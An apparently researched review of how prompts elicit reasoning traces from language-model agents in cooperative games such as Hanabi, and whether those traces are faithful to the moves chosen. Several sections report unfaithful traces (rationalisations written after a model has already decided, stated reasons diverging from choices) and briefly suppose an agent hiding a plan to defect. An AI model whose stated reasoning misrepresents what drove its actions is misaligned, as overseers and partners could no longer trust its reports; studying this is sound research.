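# Reasoning traces from dialogue agents in cooperative games: how prompts elicit them and whether they are faithful

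## Cooperative games, dialogue agents and reasoning traces

A large language model can play a card game or a word game if a program describes the position to it in text and reads its reply as a move. A dialogue agent is a language model that does this over many turns, exchanging messages with partners and often making moves as well. Before settling on a move or message, the agent commonly writes a reasoning trace, which is text about the position, such as what is on the table, what a partner probably knows and which options look good. Researchers use traces because writing one may improve play and reading one seems to show why the agent moved as it did. In cooperative games, that reason matters as much to the partners as to an observer, because the partners often have to guess it before they can respond well.

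### The agent loop

A language model by itself only continues a text, so another program has to run the game. In *PLAYPEN*, a training environment with fifteen dialogue games, Horst, Mazzaccara and colleagues (2025) call this program the Game Master. It prompts each player separately. In Taboo, where one player must describe a word without using certain other words, the Game Master gives the describer the target and the forbidden words, then passes the describer's clue to the guesser along with the guesser's own instructions. Horst and colleagues record a game between players A and B as one transcript, which lists the state of the game, A's context and response, the changed state, B's context and response, and so on. B sees only what the Game Master copies into B's context. Each response contains both the reasoning trace and the move, and the program extracts the move, so the program's designer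 decides whether a partner ever reads the reasoning.

Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, ran the same kind of loop on the card game Hanabi with 17 models. On each turn, their program sends the model a description of the table and a numbered list of legal moves. The model replies with its reasoning, a rating from −1 to 1 for every legal move, and the number of the move it chooses. The program passes that number to a game engine, which updates the state before the next player's turn. The scaffold is the fixed prompt structure that determines what the model receives and what it must write each turn.

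An agent has access to information from earlier calls only if the scaffold puts it back into the context. Ramesh and colleagues found it infeasible to resend each player's earlier prompts and responses in games longer than 30 turns, and with their simplest prompt, most models' games averaged more than 60 turns. Late in the game, an agent therefore works from a new description of the game state or from notes it wrote on its previous turn.

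Extracting the move sometimes fails. In the Hanabi games, GPT-4o occasionally chose an invalid move, and models from the Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemini families sometimes broke the output format. Ramesh and colleagues advise calling the model again until it returns something valid, so a game log may hold the trace from a second or third attempt. Horst and colleagues let a game end as aborted, and they compute their score by multiplying the share of validly played games by the quality of play in those games.

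### Shared goals and mixed motives

A game is fully cooperative when all players receive the same score. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, use a standard formal version. At time t, each player partially observes the state and chooses an action based on its own history of observations and actions. Everyone then receives the same reward $r_t$, which depends on the state and the joint action. The players all try to maximize the expected value of $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where the discount factor γ gives later rewards less weight.

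Coordination can be hard even when players share a score. In the lever game that Hu and colleagues use as an illustration, two strangers each pull one of ten levers and score a point only if they pull the same one. They can do no better than chance, an average of 0.1. If one lever is instead worth 0.9, picking at random among the other nine scores about 0.11 on average, but two players who both realise that the odd lever is the only one they can single out will score 0.9. Neither player has any motive to cheat, so the whole difficulty is predicting what the partner will do.

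In a mixed-motive game, the players gain from cooperating, but each can gain more by exploiting the others. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. In the public goods game, each player decides how much money to put into a common pot, which the organiser multiplies and divides equally among the players. The group earns most when everyone contributes, but each player earns more by keeping their money.

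This difference affects how to interpret a trace. An agent in a fully cooperative game cannot gain at its partner's expense, so a gap between its reasoning and its messages probably comes from error or from having too few words available. In a mixed-motive game, the same gap may reflect a plan to defect. Some of the most direct tests of traces use poker, which is even less cooperative because one player's gain is another's loss. Applying their results to players who share a goal therefore requires a separate argument.

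### Hanabi and hidden information

Hanabi is the fully cooperative game that researchers have studied most closely for this purpose. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) sets out its rules. Two to five players try to build five stacks of cards, one for each colour, in order from 1 to 5. The deck has 50 cards, and each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. Players hold five cards each (four in games of four or five players) and can see everyone's cards except their own. On each turn, a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays a card. To give a hint, the player uses one of the team's eight information tokens and points out all the cards of one colour or one rank in another player's hand. Discarding a card recovers a token. A played card goes on its stack if it is the next in order; otherwise the team loses the card and one of its three lives.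 Completing a stack also recovers a token. The game ends when the team has completed all five stacks, when it has lost its third life, or when the deck has run out and everyone has taken one last turn. The score is the number of cards on the stacks, at most 25. Under the published rules, a team that loses all its lives scores zero, but much of the research, including that of Ramesh and colleagues, counts the cards played up to that point.

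Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to identify both the colour and the rank of all 25 cards it wants to play. Players make up the shortfall by inferring why a partner acted. Suppose the red stack is empty and a player is told that one of her cards is red. She has no direct evidence that the card is a 1, but her partner would have had little reason to mention it otherwise, so she plays it.

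Experienced players also use a more advanced manoeuvre called the finesse. One player tells a second that he holds a 2. The card is the red 2, which can't be played yet, but he will probably take it for the white 2, which can. A third player foresees this mistake and concludes that the hint makes sense only if she holds the red 1. She plays her newest card, which makes the red 2 playable, so one hint token is enough to get two cards played. Bard and colleagues class this as theory of mind, which means explaining and predicting others' behaviour through their beliefs and intentions.

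A model can fail completely to separate what it knows from what its partner knows. In one opening turn that Ramesh and colleagues reproduce, a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, had a partner who held a yellow 1 and a white 1, both immediately playable. In its trace, the model dismissed the useful hints as redundant because the partner supposedly knew those cards already, though Hanabi players cannot see their own hands. Itrather hinted at the partner's 3s, which nobody could play. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, finds a similar weakness across games. Language-model agents could match specially trained agents at Overcooked, a kitchen game that depends mainly on the environment, but most barely scored at Hanabi. Those Hanabi results come from models of GPT-4-turbo's generation, and newer models play much better.

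### Self-play and cross-play

A Hanabi score is hard to interpret unless we know who the agent's partners were. In self-play an agent plays with itself, while in cross-play, as *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) defines it, agents from independent training runs of the same algorithm play together. Hu and colleagues compared the two for agents trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by the score. The agents averaged 23.97 points with the partner they had trained with and 2.52 with agents from other runs. Each pair had developed its own conventions for what hints meant. In one mismatch, an agent hinted a certain colour to tell its partner to discard the first card, but the partner took the hint as an instruction to play the second.

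For language models, self-play usually means that separate instances of the same model play together, and cross-play means that different models do. Ramesh and colleagues put one Grok-3-mini agent into teams of the weaker o4-mini and found that the scores fell between the two models' self-play scores. They call this result preliminary, and it comes from a single pair of models. The survey likewise reports that language-model agents keep their performance with unfamiliar partners. A plausible reason is that they never trained with one fixed partner, so they don't rely on conventions that only that partner knows. Self-play still calls for caution when studying traces, because two copies of a model can share a habit that neither writes down, and a team that coordinates through such a habit may score well whatever its traces contain.

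### From chain-of-thought prompting to reasoning models

The usual way of obtaining a trace comes from *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), by Wei, Wang and colleagues. They define a chain of thought as a series of intermediate reasoning steps in natural language that lead to the final output. They elicited these chains without any training by placing worked examples, with the reasoning written out, before the new question. Most of their arithmetic tests used eight examples. On GSM8K, a set of math word problems, this more than doubled the performance of the largest GPT and PaLM models. The gain appeared only in models with around 100 billion parameters (adjustable weights) or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical chains and did worse than when they answered directly.

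Wei and colleagues also tested what caused the gain. Performance stayed near the baseline when the model wrote a row of dots in place of the reasoning, and when it gave the reasoning after the answer, so both the content of the reasoning and its position mattered. They wrote that a chain suggests how the model might have reached its answer, but they left open what computation the model actually performed. Later prompts often dropped the examples and told the model to think step by step.

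A trace like this, written because the prompt asks for it, is a prompted trace. A reasoning model has learned in training to write a long trace before answering, without being asked. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) reports that modern models trained to follow instructions also write step-by-step answers unprompted, and that a chain-of-thought prompt may now interfere with them. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025) cites tests on cognitive psychology tasks in which adding such a prompt made reasoning models significantly worse.

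The prompt's remaining role is largely to control how much the model reasons and in what form. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* describes ChatGPT counting references in two conversations. It got the number wrong after thinking for under five seconds in one, and right after about 400 seconds in the other. The paper recommends telling the model outright to think hard. A prompt can also switch the trace off. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) found that models prompted to skip their thinking text did as well as before or better when they had many attempts at a problem and needed only one success. None of this evidence comes from cooperative games, where a bad move on one turn damages every later turn and the agent cannot take the best of several tries.

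A single turn from a reasoning model can contain two traces, one written during its trained thinking stage and one written because the prompt requires it, and a finding about one may not hold for the other. Ramesh and colleagues reproduce a turn by o4-mini, a reasoning model, in which a paragraph headed "Reasoning" precedes the move. The model wrote that paragraph because the prompt required it, and the reproduced turn doesn't include any text from the earlier thinking stage. For DeepSeek-R1 and two Qwen models, the researchers logged the models' own reasoning traces.

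### One turn, and three questions about it

The following turn is invented but follows the format of the real ones. Two players are midway through a game of Hanabi, and the agent is about to move.

| Part of the turn | Invented content |
|---|---|
| Observation | Stacks: red 2, yellow 1, green 0, white 3, blue 1. Three information tokens. The partner holds white 1, red 3, green 4, yellow 5 and blue 3, and has received no hints. The agent knows nothing about its own cards. The legal moves include 10 (hint red) and 16 (hint rank 3). |
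| Trace | "The red 3 is playable and my partner does not know it. A hint about 3s would also point to the blue 3, which does not fit yet. A hint about red points to one card only, and my partner will wonder why I mentioned it. I will hint red." |
| Stated conclusion | Hint red. |
| Executed move | The program finds the number 10 in the reply and tells the partner that the second card is red. |

Testing whether writing the trace helps the team requires comparing scores from many games played with and without it. A single good hint is not enough evidence, since the agent might have given the same hint without writing any reasoning.

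The executed move agrees with the trace here. If the model had written 16 at the end of the same paragraph, the program would have carried out the hint about 3s instead, because it reads only the number. This kind of agreement is consistency, and an observer can check it from the output alone. It does fail in practice. Ramesh and colleagues saw models rate a move they did not choose higher than the one they chose, and this happened more often in models without reasoning training.

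A trace is faithful to the degree that it reflects the factors behind the move. Suppose the agent hints red only because it tends to hint the colour of any playable card it sees. It could still write the sentence about the blue 3, but that sentence would be a rationalisation, a justification that leaves out what decided the move. Comparing the trace with the move cannot show whether the trace is faithful, because both would be the same in either case. A researcher has to intervene, for instance by editing the trace so that it recommends the hint about 3s, and see whether the move changes.

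One example shows how little a reader can infer from a trace. Ramesh and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct further on games played by stronger models and gave it the same opening position again. It hinted its partner's 1s, an excellent move. The trace gave as a reason that the hint would point to exactly one card, but it pointed to two. The hint would have been good either way, so the error does not reveal whether the stated reason influenced the choice. Outside games, *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports that when the prompt included a cue, most traces from the small model Qwen3-1.7B contained no step that durably changed its expected success by 0.1 or more.

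## Prompts that make an agent reason before it moves

The wording of a prompt largely determines what a prompted trace contains. The prompt can call for a one-sentence explanation or a full calculation, require a forecast of the partner's move, and put the reason before or after the move. Most of the detailed experiments on these choices date from 2023 and 2024, when models wrote little reasoning unless told to. Their scores are now out of date, but the prompt forms are still in use.

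### The main prompt forms

The shortest form asks for a brief explanation and then an action. Agashe, Fan and colleagues (2023) used it in *LLM-Coordination* for fully cooperative games, including Hanabi and Overcooked. Their prompt gives the rules and tells the model to reply only with "Explanation:" and a brief reason, then "Action:" and one move. An invented reply in Overcooked is "Explanation: The cooker needs one more onion and I am holding one. Action: place onion in c0." A program can easily separate the two parts, but such a short explanation leaves little room to compare options.

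Prompts for free step-by-step reasoning, usually "Let's think step by step", let the model decide what to reason about. *LLM Strategic Reasoning* (2025) compares play with and without such an instruction in matrix games, where each player picks a row or column of a payoff table. The basic prompt ends with "do not include any thinking process", while the other version adds a few sentences to elicit reasoning. A reasoning model given the basic prompt may still reason but leave that reasoning out of its visible answer.

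A third form, ReAct, alternates thoughts with actions, so the agent can reason again after each new piece of information. Lin, Tomlin and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-Oriented Dialogue for Human-AI Collaboration*, applied it to a fully cooperative task in which a user and an assistant plan a day out. The assistant can search a database of places, only the user knows the user's preferences, and both receive the same score for the final itinerary. The researchers put one or two human dialogues into GPT-3's prompt as examples and inserted steps labelled "think". One such step begins "I am losing the most points from the travel time between events" and concludes that the user should reject the proposal. The scores don't isolate what the think steps contributed. Even with these steps, GPT-3 would sometimes search for museums and then propose the unchanged results as the itinerary.

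Worked demonstrations give the model a complete piece of reasoning to imitate. In *Strategic Reasoning with Language Models*, Gandhi, Sadigh and Goodman (2023) used a program to generate these demonstrations from small games. Each demonstration searches through the possible outcomes, assigns them values and, where something is hidden, forms a belief about it. In one example, Gopher chooses between a1 and a2 while Bob chooses between b1 and b2. The demonstration first works out Bob's move. Depending on Gopher's choice, b1 would give Bob 7 or 3, an average of 5, and b2 would give him 5 or 1, an average of 3, so he will play b1. Against b1, Gopher gets 8 from a1 and 4 from a2, so the demonstration's answer is a1.

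Gandhi and colleagues gave two such demonstrations to OpenAI's code-davinci-002 and counted how often it chose the best reply in new games.

| Game | No reasoning | "Let's think step by step" | Two examples without reasoning | Two worked demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both players choose at once | 10 of 35 | 17 of 35 | 13 of 35 | 35 of 35 |
| One player moves first | 21 of 35 | 19 of 35 | 25 of 35 | 35 of 35 |
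| Two stages | 9 of 30 | 11 of 30 | 8 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Both players maximize the total | 22 of 35 | 23 of 35 | 21 of 35 | 35 of 35 |

The last row is the closest to a fully cooperative game. Its demonstrations showed only self-interested players, so the model had to adapt the procedure to a goal given only in an instruction. Free step-by-step reasoning made little difference in that row and slightly worsened play when one player moved first. The advantage of demonstrations also depended on the model. The small text-curie-001 made 27 correct choices out of 35 in the simultaneous games with or without the reasoning.

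The belief component mattered most when the partner had information that the agent lacked. In 50 games where the other player announced a move and might be lying, the agent chose the best reply in all 50 with the full prompt and in 33 without the belief component. Gandhi and colleagues also had 11 people play a mixed-motive game in which they negotiated with three agents over how to split a set of objects. The agent with the full prompt scored 7.6 points on average, compared with 6.7 without the belief component and 4.8 without any reasoning. With so few participants, these averages are only suggestive.

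The last form divides the reply into labelled fields that a program can check. In the dialogues of Lin and colleagues, every message carries a label such as "propose" or "accept", which determines how the program handles it. Gandhi and colleagues let the model reason freely until it wrote "agent action:", then restricted the next words to valid moves. A field can also hold part of the reasoning. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) has each agent state a belief about the other players and records the best response alongside it. When the belief has its own field, a program can work out the best move given that belief and flag any other move. In a free paragraph, someone first has to decide which sentence states the belief, and may get it wrong.

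### Predicting the partner's move first

In social chain-of-thought, the agent predicts its partner's move before choosing its own. The first prompt is a question such as "Which option do you predict the other player will choose?" The agent can answer with a single letter, which is then the whole reasoning trace. The program copies the answer into a second prompt. In the version used in *Position* (2024), a paper on theory-of-mind tests, the second prompt begins "Given that you predict the other player will choose Option J in round 5" and continues with a question about which option is best.

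Akata, Schulz and colleagues introduced the method in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, a 2023 preprint that *Nature Human Behaviour* published in 2025. They tested GPT-4, Claude 2, Llama 2 70B and two older OpenAI models in ten-round games between two players, each with two options. The prompt stated the payoffs in words, listed the results so far and asked for a choice between neutral labels such as J and F. The models answered with a single token, so they wrote no reasoning in the basic condition.

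The revealing failure came in the Battle of the Sexes, a game in which two people want to spend an evening together but one prefers football and the other ballet. If they choose the same event, the one who prefers it gets 10 points and the other gets 7. If they choose differently, both get nothing. The unequal scores keep the game from being fully cooperative, but neither player gains from a mismatch, so much of the difficulty is still predicting the partner's choice. People often solve it by taking turns.

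Akata and colleagues paired GPT-4 with a simple program that alternated between the two events. GPT-4 chose its own favourite in every round and so matched its partner only half the time. It kept doing this when the researchers changed the order of the options, their labels, the currency and the cover story. GPT-4 could predict the alternation when asked, but it didn't use that prediction when choosing. It correctly predicted its partner's next move from round 5 onwards, and from round 3 when it saw the same game as an outside observer.

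With social chain-of-thought, GPT-4 began to alternate from round 5 and matched the alternating program in 8 of 10 rounds. The published grid of results also includes the swapped seats, where the prompted model matched the program in only 3 rounds, compared with 5 for plain GPT-4. Ten rounds against a fixed program is a small sample in either seat, so the trials with people are stronger evidence.

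In those trials, 195 people each played ten rounds of the Battle of the Sexes and ten of the prisoner's dilemma. They knew only that their opponent might be a person or an artificial agent, but everyone actually played GPT-4, either with or without the prediction step. In the Battle of the Sexes, the prediction step led to more matching choices and higher scores for the participants. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation rose slightly, but participants' scores did not detectably change. Participants were also more likely to believe that GPT-4 was human when it used the prediction step.

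The two games differ in how much a prediction can help. Someone who knows that their partner will choose football should choose football too. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, defecting is the better reply to either prediction, so an agent that strictly followed the procedure would never cooperate. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) argues more broadly that predicting and then replying can bring players to an equilibrium of the single round, but generally can't sustain cooperation that depends on how a move affects later rounds. An equilibrium here is a pair of choices that neither player would change alone. The same limitation should apply to Hanabi, where the value of a hint depends entirely on what the partner does with it afterwards.

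A correct prediction doesn't guarantee a good move either. In *Position*, Mistral Large 2 played the Battle of the Sexes against partners that always made the same choice. It predicted their choices correctly about 95% of the time but still played poorly.

*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) describes a newer reasoning model that reviews the history, forms a hypothesis about its opponent and calculates expected payoffs before it moves, which covers much of what the social prompt was designed to elicit. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) reports that an explicit prediction step still raised payoffs for several newer models in the inspection game, though the size of the gain depended on how well a model played without it. In that game, one player wants to catch the other breaking a rule, so the result is weak evidence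 about partners with a shared goal.

*Beyond Sally-Anne* (2026) is closer to the cooperative case because its players have to coordinate based on what each can expect the other to know. Weaker models prompted to reason about their partner's knowledge often did so incoherently and contradicted what the prompt said each player knew. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemma 4 31B consistently turned coherent reasoning into the right choice. Longer reasoning may not fix this. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that on theory-of-mind tasks, reasoning models generally did no better than comparable models without reasoning training, and that limiting the length of their reasoning improved their results.

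### An agent built from three calls

The Hanabi agent in *LLM-Coordination* splits each turn into three calls to the same model. The first call receives the partner's last action and the new game state, and returns an explanation of that action, including the partner's intention, and a suggestion for the next hint. The second call chooses a move in the "Explanation:" and "Action:" format. The third checks whether that move follows the rules and avoids ending the game immediately. It finishes with "Verification: Okay" or "Verification: Not Okay", so the program can filter out a bad move.

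Suppose Bob has just hinted red while the red stack is empty. In the first call, the agent might conclude that Bob wants it to play the red card, and in the second it would propose playing it. In the third, it would consider how many lives remain in case the card is not the red 1.

Agashe and colleagues removed the steps in turn to measure their effect. With all three calls, GPT-4-turbo scored 13.33 on average. Without the call that interprets the partner, it scored 10.33. With verification removed too, it scored 4.33 and lost all three lives in every game, which never happened in the versions with verification. Those games would have scored zero under the published rules, which would make the effect of verification larger.

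The experiment supports the verification step better than the interpretation step. The averages are all multiples of one third, which suggests three games per version, and a three-point difference between samples that small could easily shrink with more games. Agashe and colleagues reported no version with interpretation but without verification, so it is unclear whether a better reading of the partner would have prevented the fatal mistakes. The first call also recommends a hint, so its benefit might come from that recommendation or from the extra reasoning, and have little to do with understanding why the partner acted.

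A second game gives the interpretation step some further support. In CollabEscape, two agents repair generators and try to escape a pursuer, and the team wins if either gets away. Across two scenarios with three trials each, GPT-4-turbo won five of six games (83%) with the step and three of six (50%) without it. In CollabCapture, where the agents chase an adversary whose position they can see, they won every game either way, in an average of 3.5 turns with the step and 4.75 without it. Agashe and colleagues attribute the smaller benefit to the visible map, which already gives an agent most of the information it needs.

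They also gave the models 198 multiple-choice questions about positions in these games. GPT-4-turbo did well on questions about a partner's intentions and needs, but even the best model chose the right joint action less than 40% of the time. As with GPT-4 and the alternating partner, understanding a partner did not reliably lead to the right move.

These results come from 2024 models. Stronger models make fewer elementary errors at Hanabi, so a separate verification call probably helps them less than it helped GPT-4-turbo.

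### When the reason comes after the move

Each token a language model writes can depend only on the text before it, so if the agent names its move first and explains it afterwards, the explanation can't have influenced the choice. Text that follows a move can still stop it, as the verification text in LLM-Coordination can, because it comes before the program carries out the proposed move. An explanation can also influence the next turn if the scaffold copies it into the next prompt.

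Asking a model to reason after it answers, instead of before, can change both its choice and its reasons. In the arithmetic tests by Wei and colleagues, reasoning written after the answer gave almost none of the usual benefit. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) compared the two orders on moral dilemmas. Models that reasoned first chose to save the larger group more often than models that decided first, yet their reasons appealed more to duties and rules and less to consequences. This mismatch suggests that the stated reasons are a poor guide to what shifted the decisions. The dilemmas had no partner and no later turns, so the result shows only that the order can matter, and its effect in cooperative games would need a separate test.

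A reason written before a move can affect the move, but may not. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) makes this point about reasoning in general. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) found that instruction-tuned models often settle on an answer before writing any reasoning. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) found similar early decisions when reasoning models choose whether to use a tool.

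Reasoning models complicate the order further. Many of them write the reasoning they were trained to produce between special markers, then give the answer, as *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) describes. An explanation that the prompt requests comes after this reasoning, during which the model may already have chosen its action. The explanation would then be much like one written after the move, even if it appears before the action in the answer. A researcher who keeps only the final answer cannot tell whether the model chose its action before writing the explanation.

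*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that the reasons a model writes are part of its decision. In the repeated games it studies, models give rationales for their moves, and these change systematically with events. Gemini, for example, wrote less about its opponent's thinking after a defection. The paper argues that rationales that merely justified the moves would not change in this way. But the pattern is compatible with either account, because a model that justified its moves afterwards would have the same history in its prompt, and its justifications could change with that history too.

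### Reasons supplied by the prompt

Some of the reasons in a trace come almost directly from the prompt. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) shows this in a mixed-motive game where an agent can keep the peace or end it for a one-time gain. When the prompt gave no end point, some agents reasoned that cooperation was worth testing because peace might last a long time. When the prompt set a limit of ten periods, Gemini cited the finite horizon in its private reasoning. When the agents could exchange messages, GPT-5 mini justified cooperating by noting that its partner had signalled cooperation in the first period.

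These reasons are sensible, since the length of a game and a partner's promises affect which move is best, but a trace that merely repeated the prompt would also contain them. The paper therefore treats the logs as a record of what the agents presented as relevant before choosing, and doesn't claim that they reveal hidden mental states with certainty.

Prompts can also supply wrong assumptions. The demonstrations by Gandhi and colleagues assume that the other player averages over the agent's possible moves. Against an opponent who anticipated the agent's reasoning, an agent using this assumption found the best reply in 28 of 35 games, while one with an additional round of reasoning found it in all 35. The first agent's traces would still have looked orderly, even though they misdescribed the opponent. The interpretation call in LLM-Coordination carries a similar risk because it requires the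 agent to state an intention behind the partner's last action every time, even if the partner discarded a card for no particular reason.

Changing a prompt's wording can alter an agent's move as well as its stated reason. In the prisoner's dilemma, Akata and colleagues found that GPT-4 never cooperated again after a single defection, even if its partner cooperated from then on. It resumed cooperating when the prompt mentioned that the other player sometimes makes mistakes. When told that the other player would defect once and otherwise cooperate, it defected in every round. GPT-4 answered with a single token, so the effect of the wording can be seen in its moves, but there is no reasoning trace to interpret.

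*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) similarly reports that agents tended to cooperate when the prompt described several rounds and a non-zero-sum game, and it cautions that its results depend on the prompt and the models. To attribute a cooperative reason to the agent, an experimenter therefore needs to run the same game under several wordings of the prompt, including at least one that doesn't mention that reason.

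## Written beliefs carried from one turn to the next

A trace can contain information that the agent will need again. In Hanabi, a hint that identifies only a player's first card as red also implies that her second card is not red. Suppose an agent infers this on turn 10, but the scaffold discards the trace and afterwards shows only the hint about the first card. By turn 15, the agent has lost the fact about the second card and cannot infer it again, because new cards join the end of the hand and the agent no longer knows whether it drew that card before or after the hint.

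A belief record avoids this loss by making part of one turn's output an input to the next. Let $o_t$ be what the agent observes at turn t, including the moves since its last turn. The model writes a new record $b_t$ from the old record $b_{t-1}$ and $o_t$, and $b_t$ goes into the prompt for turn t+1. The record replaces the earlier history, so the prompt is much shorter than one that includes every past turn. But because a language model writes the record, $b_t$ is not guaranteed to be true.

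### A belief record in a bomb-defusing game

In *Theory of Mind for Multi-Agent Collaboration via Large Language Models*, Li, Chong and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 agents a belief record in a fully cooperative game. Three agents, Alpha, Bravo and Charlie, search five rooms for five bombs. To defuse a bomb, the team must cut its wires in the right colour order, and each agent carries cutters for only two of the three colours. In each round, an agent moves to an adjacent room, inspects a bomb to learn its sequence, or uses a cutter. Each agent sees only the room it is in, but it knows where its teammates are and can send them messages. The team has 30 rounds and earns 10 points for each colour in a defused bomb's sequence, up to 90.

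The model's input held only the rules and the last two rounds of play, so an agent could no longer see a bomb's sequence it had read three rounds earlier unless someone had repeated it. In the version with a belief record, the agent updated a written summary before choosing each action. The summary covered the teammates' locations, the connections between rooms, what was known about each bomb and the cutters that each player carried. After inspecting bomb 1, for example, Alpha changed the summary's entry for that bomb's sequence from unknown to red. The researchers supplied a first version of the summary to show the format, but gave no rules for updating it.

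GPT-4 scored 90 with and without the written record of beliefs. The record cut the average time to finish from 28.3 rounds to 12.3 and raised the share of outputs that were valid actions from 71.8% to 86.1%. Agents trained on the game by reinforcement learning took 11.0 rounds, and a central planner with complete information took 6.0.

Each average comes from only three trials, but the gap of 16 rounds is much larger than the spread within either version (standard deviations of 2.6 and 2.0 rounds), so the record very probably helped in this game. The reason is less clear. The record repeated the room connections and the cutters, which the rules had already given much earlier in the prompt, and Li and colleagues think this repetition helped GPT-4 avoid invalid actions. They didn't test a version that repeated the rules without the running beliefs, so the experiment can't show how much of the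 improvement came from remembering the game better and how much from repeating the rules later in the prompt.

During the missions, the researchers also asked the agents about beliefs. Some questions were about the agent's own knowledge, such as whether it knew what was in room 5. Others were about whether Charlie knew what was in room 5, or whether Charlie knew that the agent knew. Human annotators judged the answers using the complete history of the game.

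| Correct answers about | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with belief record |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own knowledge | 79.0% | 80.0% | 97.2% |
| A partner's knowledge | 41.9% | 60.0% | 80.1% |
| A partner's beliefs about the agent's knowledge | 11.6% | 64.3% | 69.4% |

The record described only what the agent itself knew about the world, not what its partners knew, yet answers about partners' knowledge improved by 20 percentage points. This is probably because the record listed where everyone was. The annotators judged what a partner knew by whether the partner was in the room, had visited it before or had heard about it in a message, and a list of locations helps with the first of these. Li and colleagues suggested adding partners' knowledge to the record as a next step.

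### Three scaffolds for Hanabi

Hanabi allows a stricter test of written beliefs, because a program can compute exactly what each player has learned from the hints so far. Ramesh and colleagues gave their models three scaffolds, called Watson, Sherlock and Mycroft, which differ in how much of this computation the program does.

| Scaffold | What the prompt contains about hints | Who works out what the hints rule out | What returns from the agent's last turn |
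|---|---|---|---|
| Watson | The direct hints that every player has received | The model, afresh each turn | Nothing |
| Sherlock | The direct hints, plus the colours and ranks still possible for each card | The game engine | Nothing |
| Mycroft | The direct hints about the agent's own cards, plus all moves since its last turn | The model, in a belief record | The previous game state and the agent's full reply |

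Suppose Player 2 holds a yellow 2 and a red 5 and receives a hint about red. In Watson, the other players' prompts state that Player 2 knows the second card is red. In Sherlock, they also state that Player 2 knows the first card is not red. The researchers included partners' knowledge in Watson because models kept repeating hints without it.

The Sherlock prompt also contains general Hanabi strategy and the number of copies of each card, and it asks the model to calculate probabilities. The engine's lists take only hints into account, so the model has to subtract the cards it can see on the table, in the discard pile and in other hands. The chance that a hidden card is playable is then

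$P(\text{playable}) = \dfrac{\text{unseen copies that fit the hints and can be played now}}{\text{unseen copies that fit the hints}}$.

In Mycroft, the agent must write down what every player knows about every card. The prompt gives the steps for updating this record. The agent starts from its previous record and narrows the possibilities for the cards a hint points out, then removes the hinted colour or rank from the possibilities for the other cards in that hand. When someone plays or discards a card, the agent shifts the later cards by one position and enters the newly drawn card as unknown. Each agent keeps its own record, so two agents' records can differ on what a third agent knows.

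The reply rates all legal moves first, then gives the record, a reason and the chosen move. In the visible text, the record therefore comes too late to influence the ratings on the same turn. But all four models the researchers first tested with Mycroft were reasoning models, so they could have updated their beliefs in the thinking stage, before writing the reply. The next prompt contains the reply but not the thinking, so its conclusions carry over only if the model wrote them in the reply.

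In a sample turn from late in a five-player Mycroft game, the agent used the stacks, the discard pile and the visible hands to calculate correctly that only five cards were unaccounted for: yellow 1, green 3, white 1, blue 3 and blue 5. Four of these were in its hand and one was in the deck. The green and blue stacks both stood at 2, so two of the five cards were playable, and the agent gave each of the two cards it knew least about a 40% chance of being playable.

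The agent had ruled out the yellow 1 for its second card and put the chance that the card was playable at 50%. This was too low, because its first card had to be the white 1 or the blue 5, which left three possibilities for the second card, two of them playable. The agent had treated each entry in its record separately and missed what the entries implied together. It discarded its third card to regain a hint token. The discard pile later showed that this card was the blue 3, which the team needed next.

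### How the scaffolds changed play

To see which parts of the prompt mattered, Ramesh and colleagues ran Grok-3-mini ten times with each of several prompts, using the same five-player deal. The model averaged 12.2 points with Watson, or 13.2 excluding one game that ended at 3 points. It averaged 14.5 with the prompt from SPIN-Bench, an earlier benchmark that supplies the engine's deductions, and 15.4 when those deductions were removed. With Sherlock, which restores the deductions and asks for probabilities, it averaged 16.1.

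The deductions did not help by themselves, but they may have helped once the prompt told the model what to do with them. The Sherlock prompt also differed in other ways, including the card counts and a warning when the final round began. With ten games of one deal, a difference of less than a point could also be due to chance. The large gap between Watson and the richer prompts is better supported.

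In the main comparison, each model played 40 games per scaffold, ten for each team size from two to five. Models trained to reason generally scored above 13 even with Watson, while the others stayed below 10. Sherlock helped the reasoning models by very different amounts. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained 4.4 points on average, but o4-mini gained only 0.6 and did no better in teams of four or five. The highest averages for any one team size were around 18 points, near the lower quartile of human scores in 80,699 games logged on BoardGameGeek.

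Among the non-reasoning models, Sherlock lowered every average except Mistral Medium 3's. The GPT-4.1 family lost 2.4 points on average, Grok-3 lost 3.9 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 4.1. In one turn, a non-reasoning model failed despite having accurate information in its prompt, which listed its first card as the yellow 5 and the yellow stack as standing at 2. The model rated playing the card at 0.9. It then wrote that the next yellow card should be a 3, but that a higher card might be safe "in some situations", and it played the 5.

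Ramesh and colleagues blame conflicting instructions, since the prompt also told the model to save critical cards such as 5s. The output order may also have contributed, because Sherlock's format put the ratings before the reason, so the model had endorsed the move before explaining it. The researchers expect that asking for the reasoning first would help.

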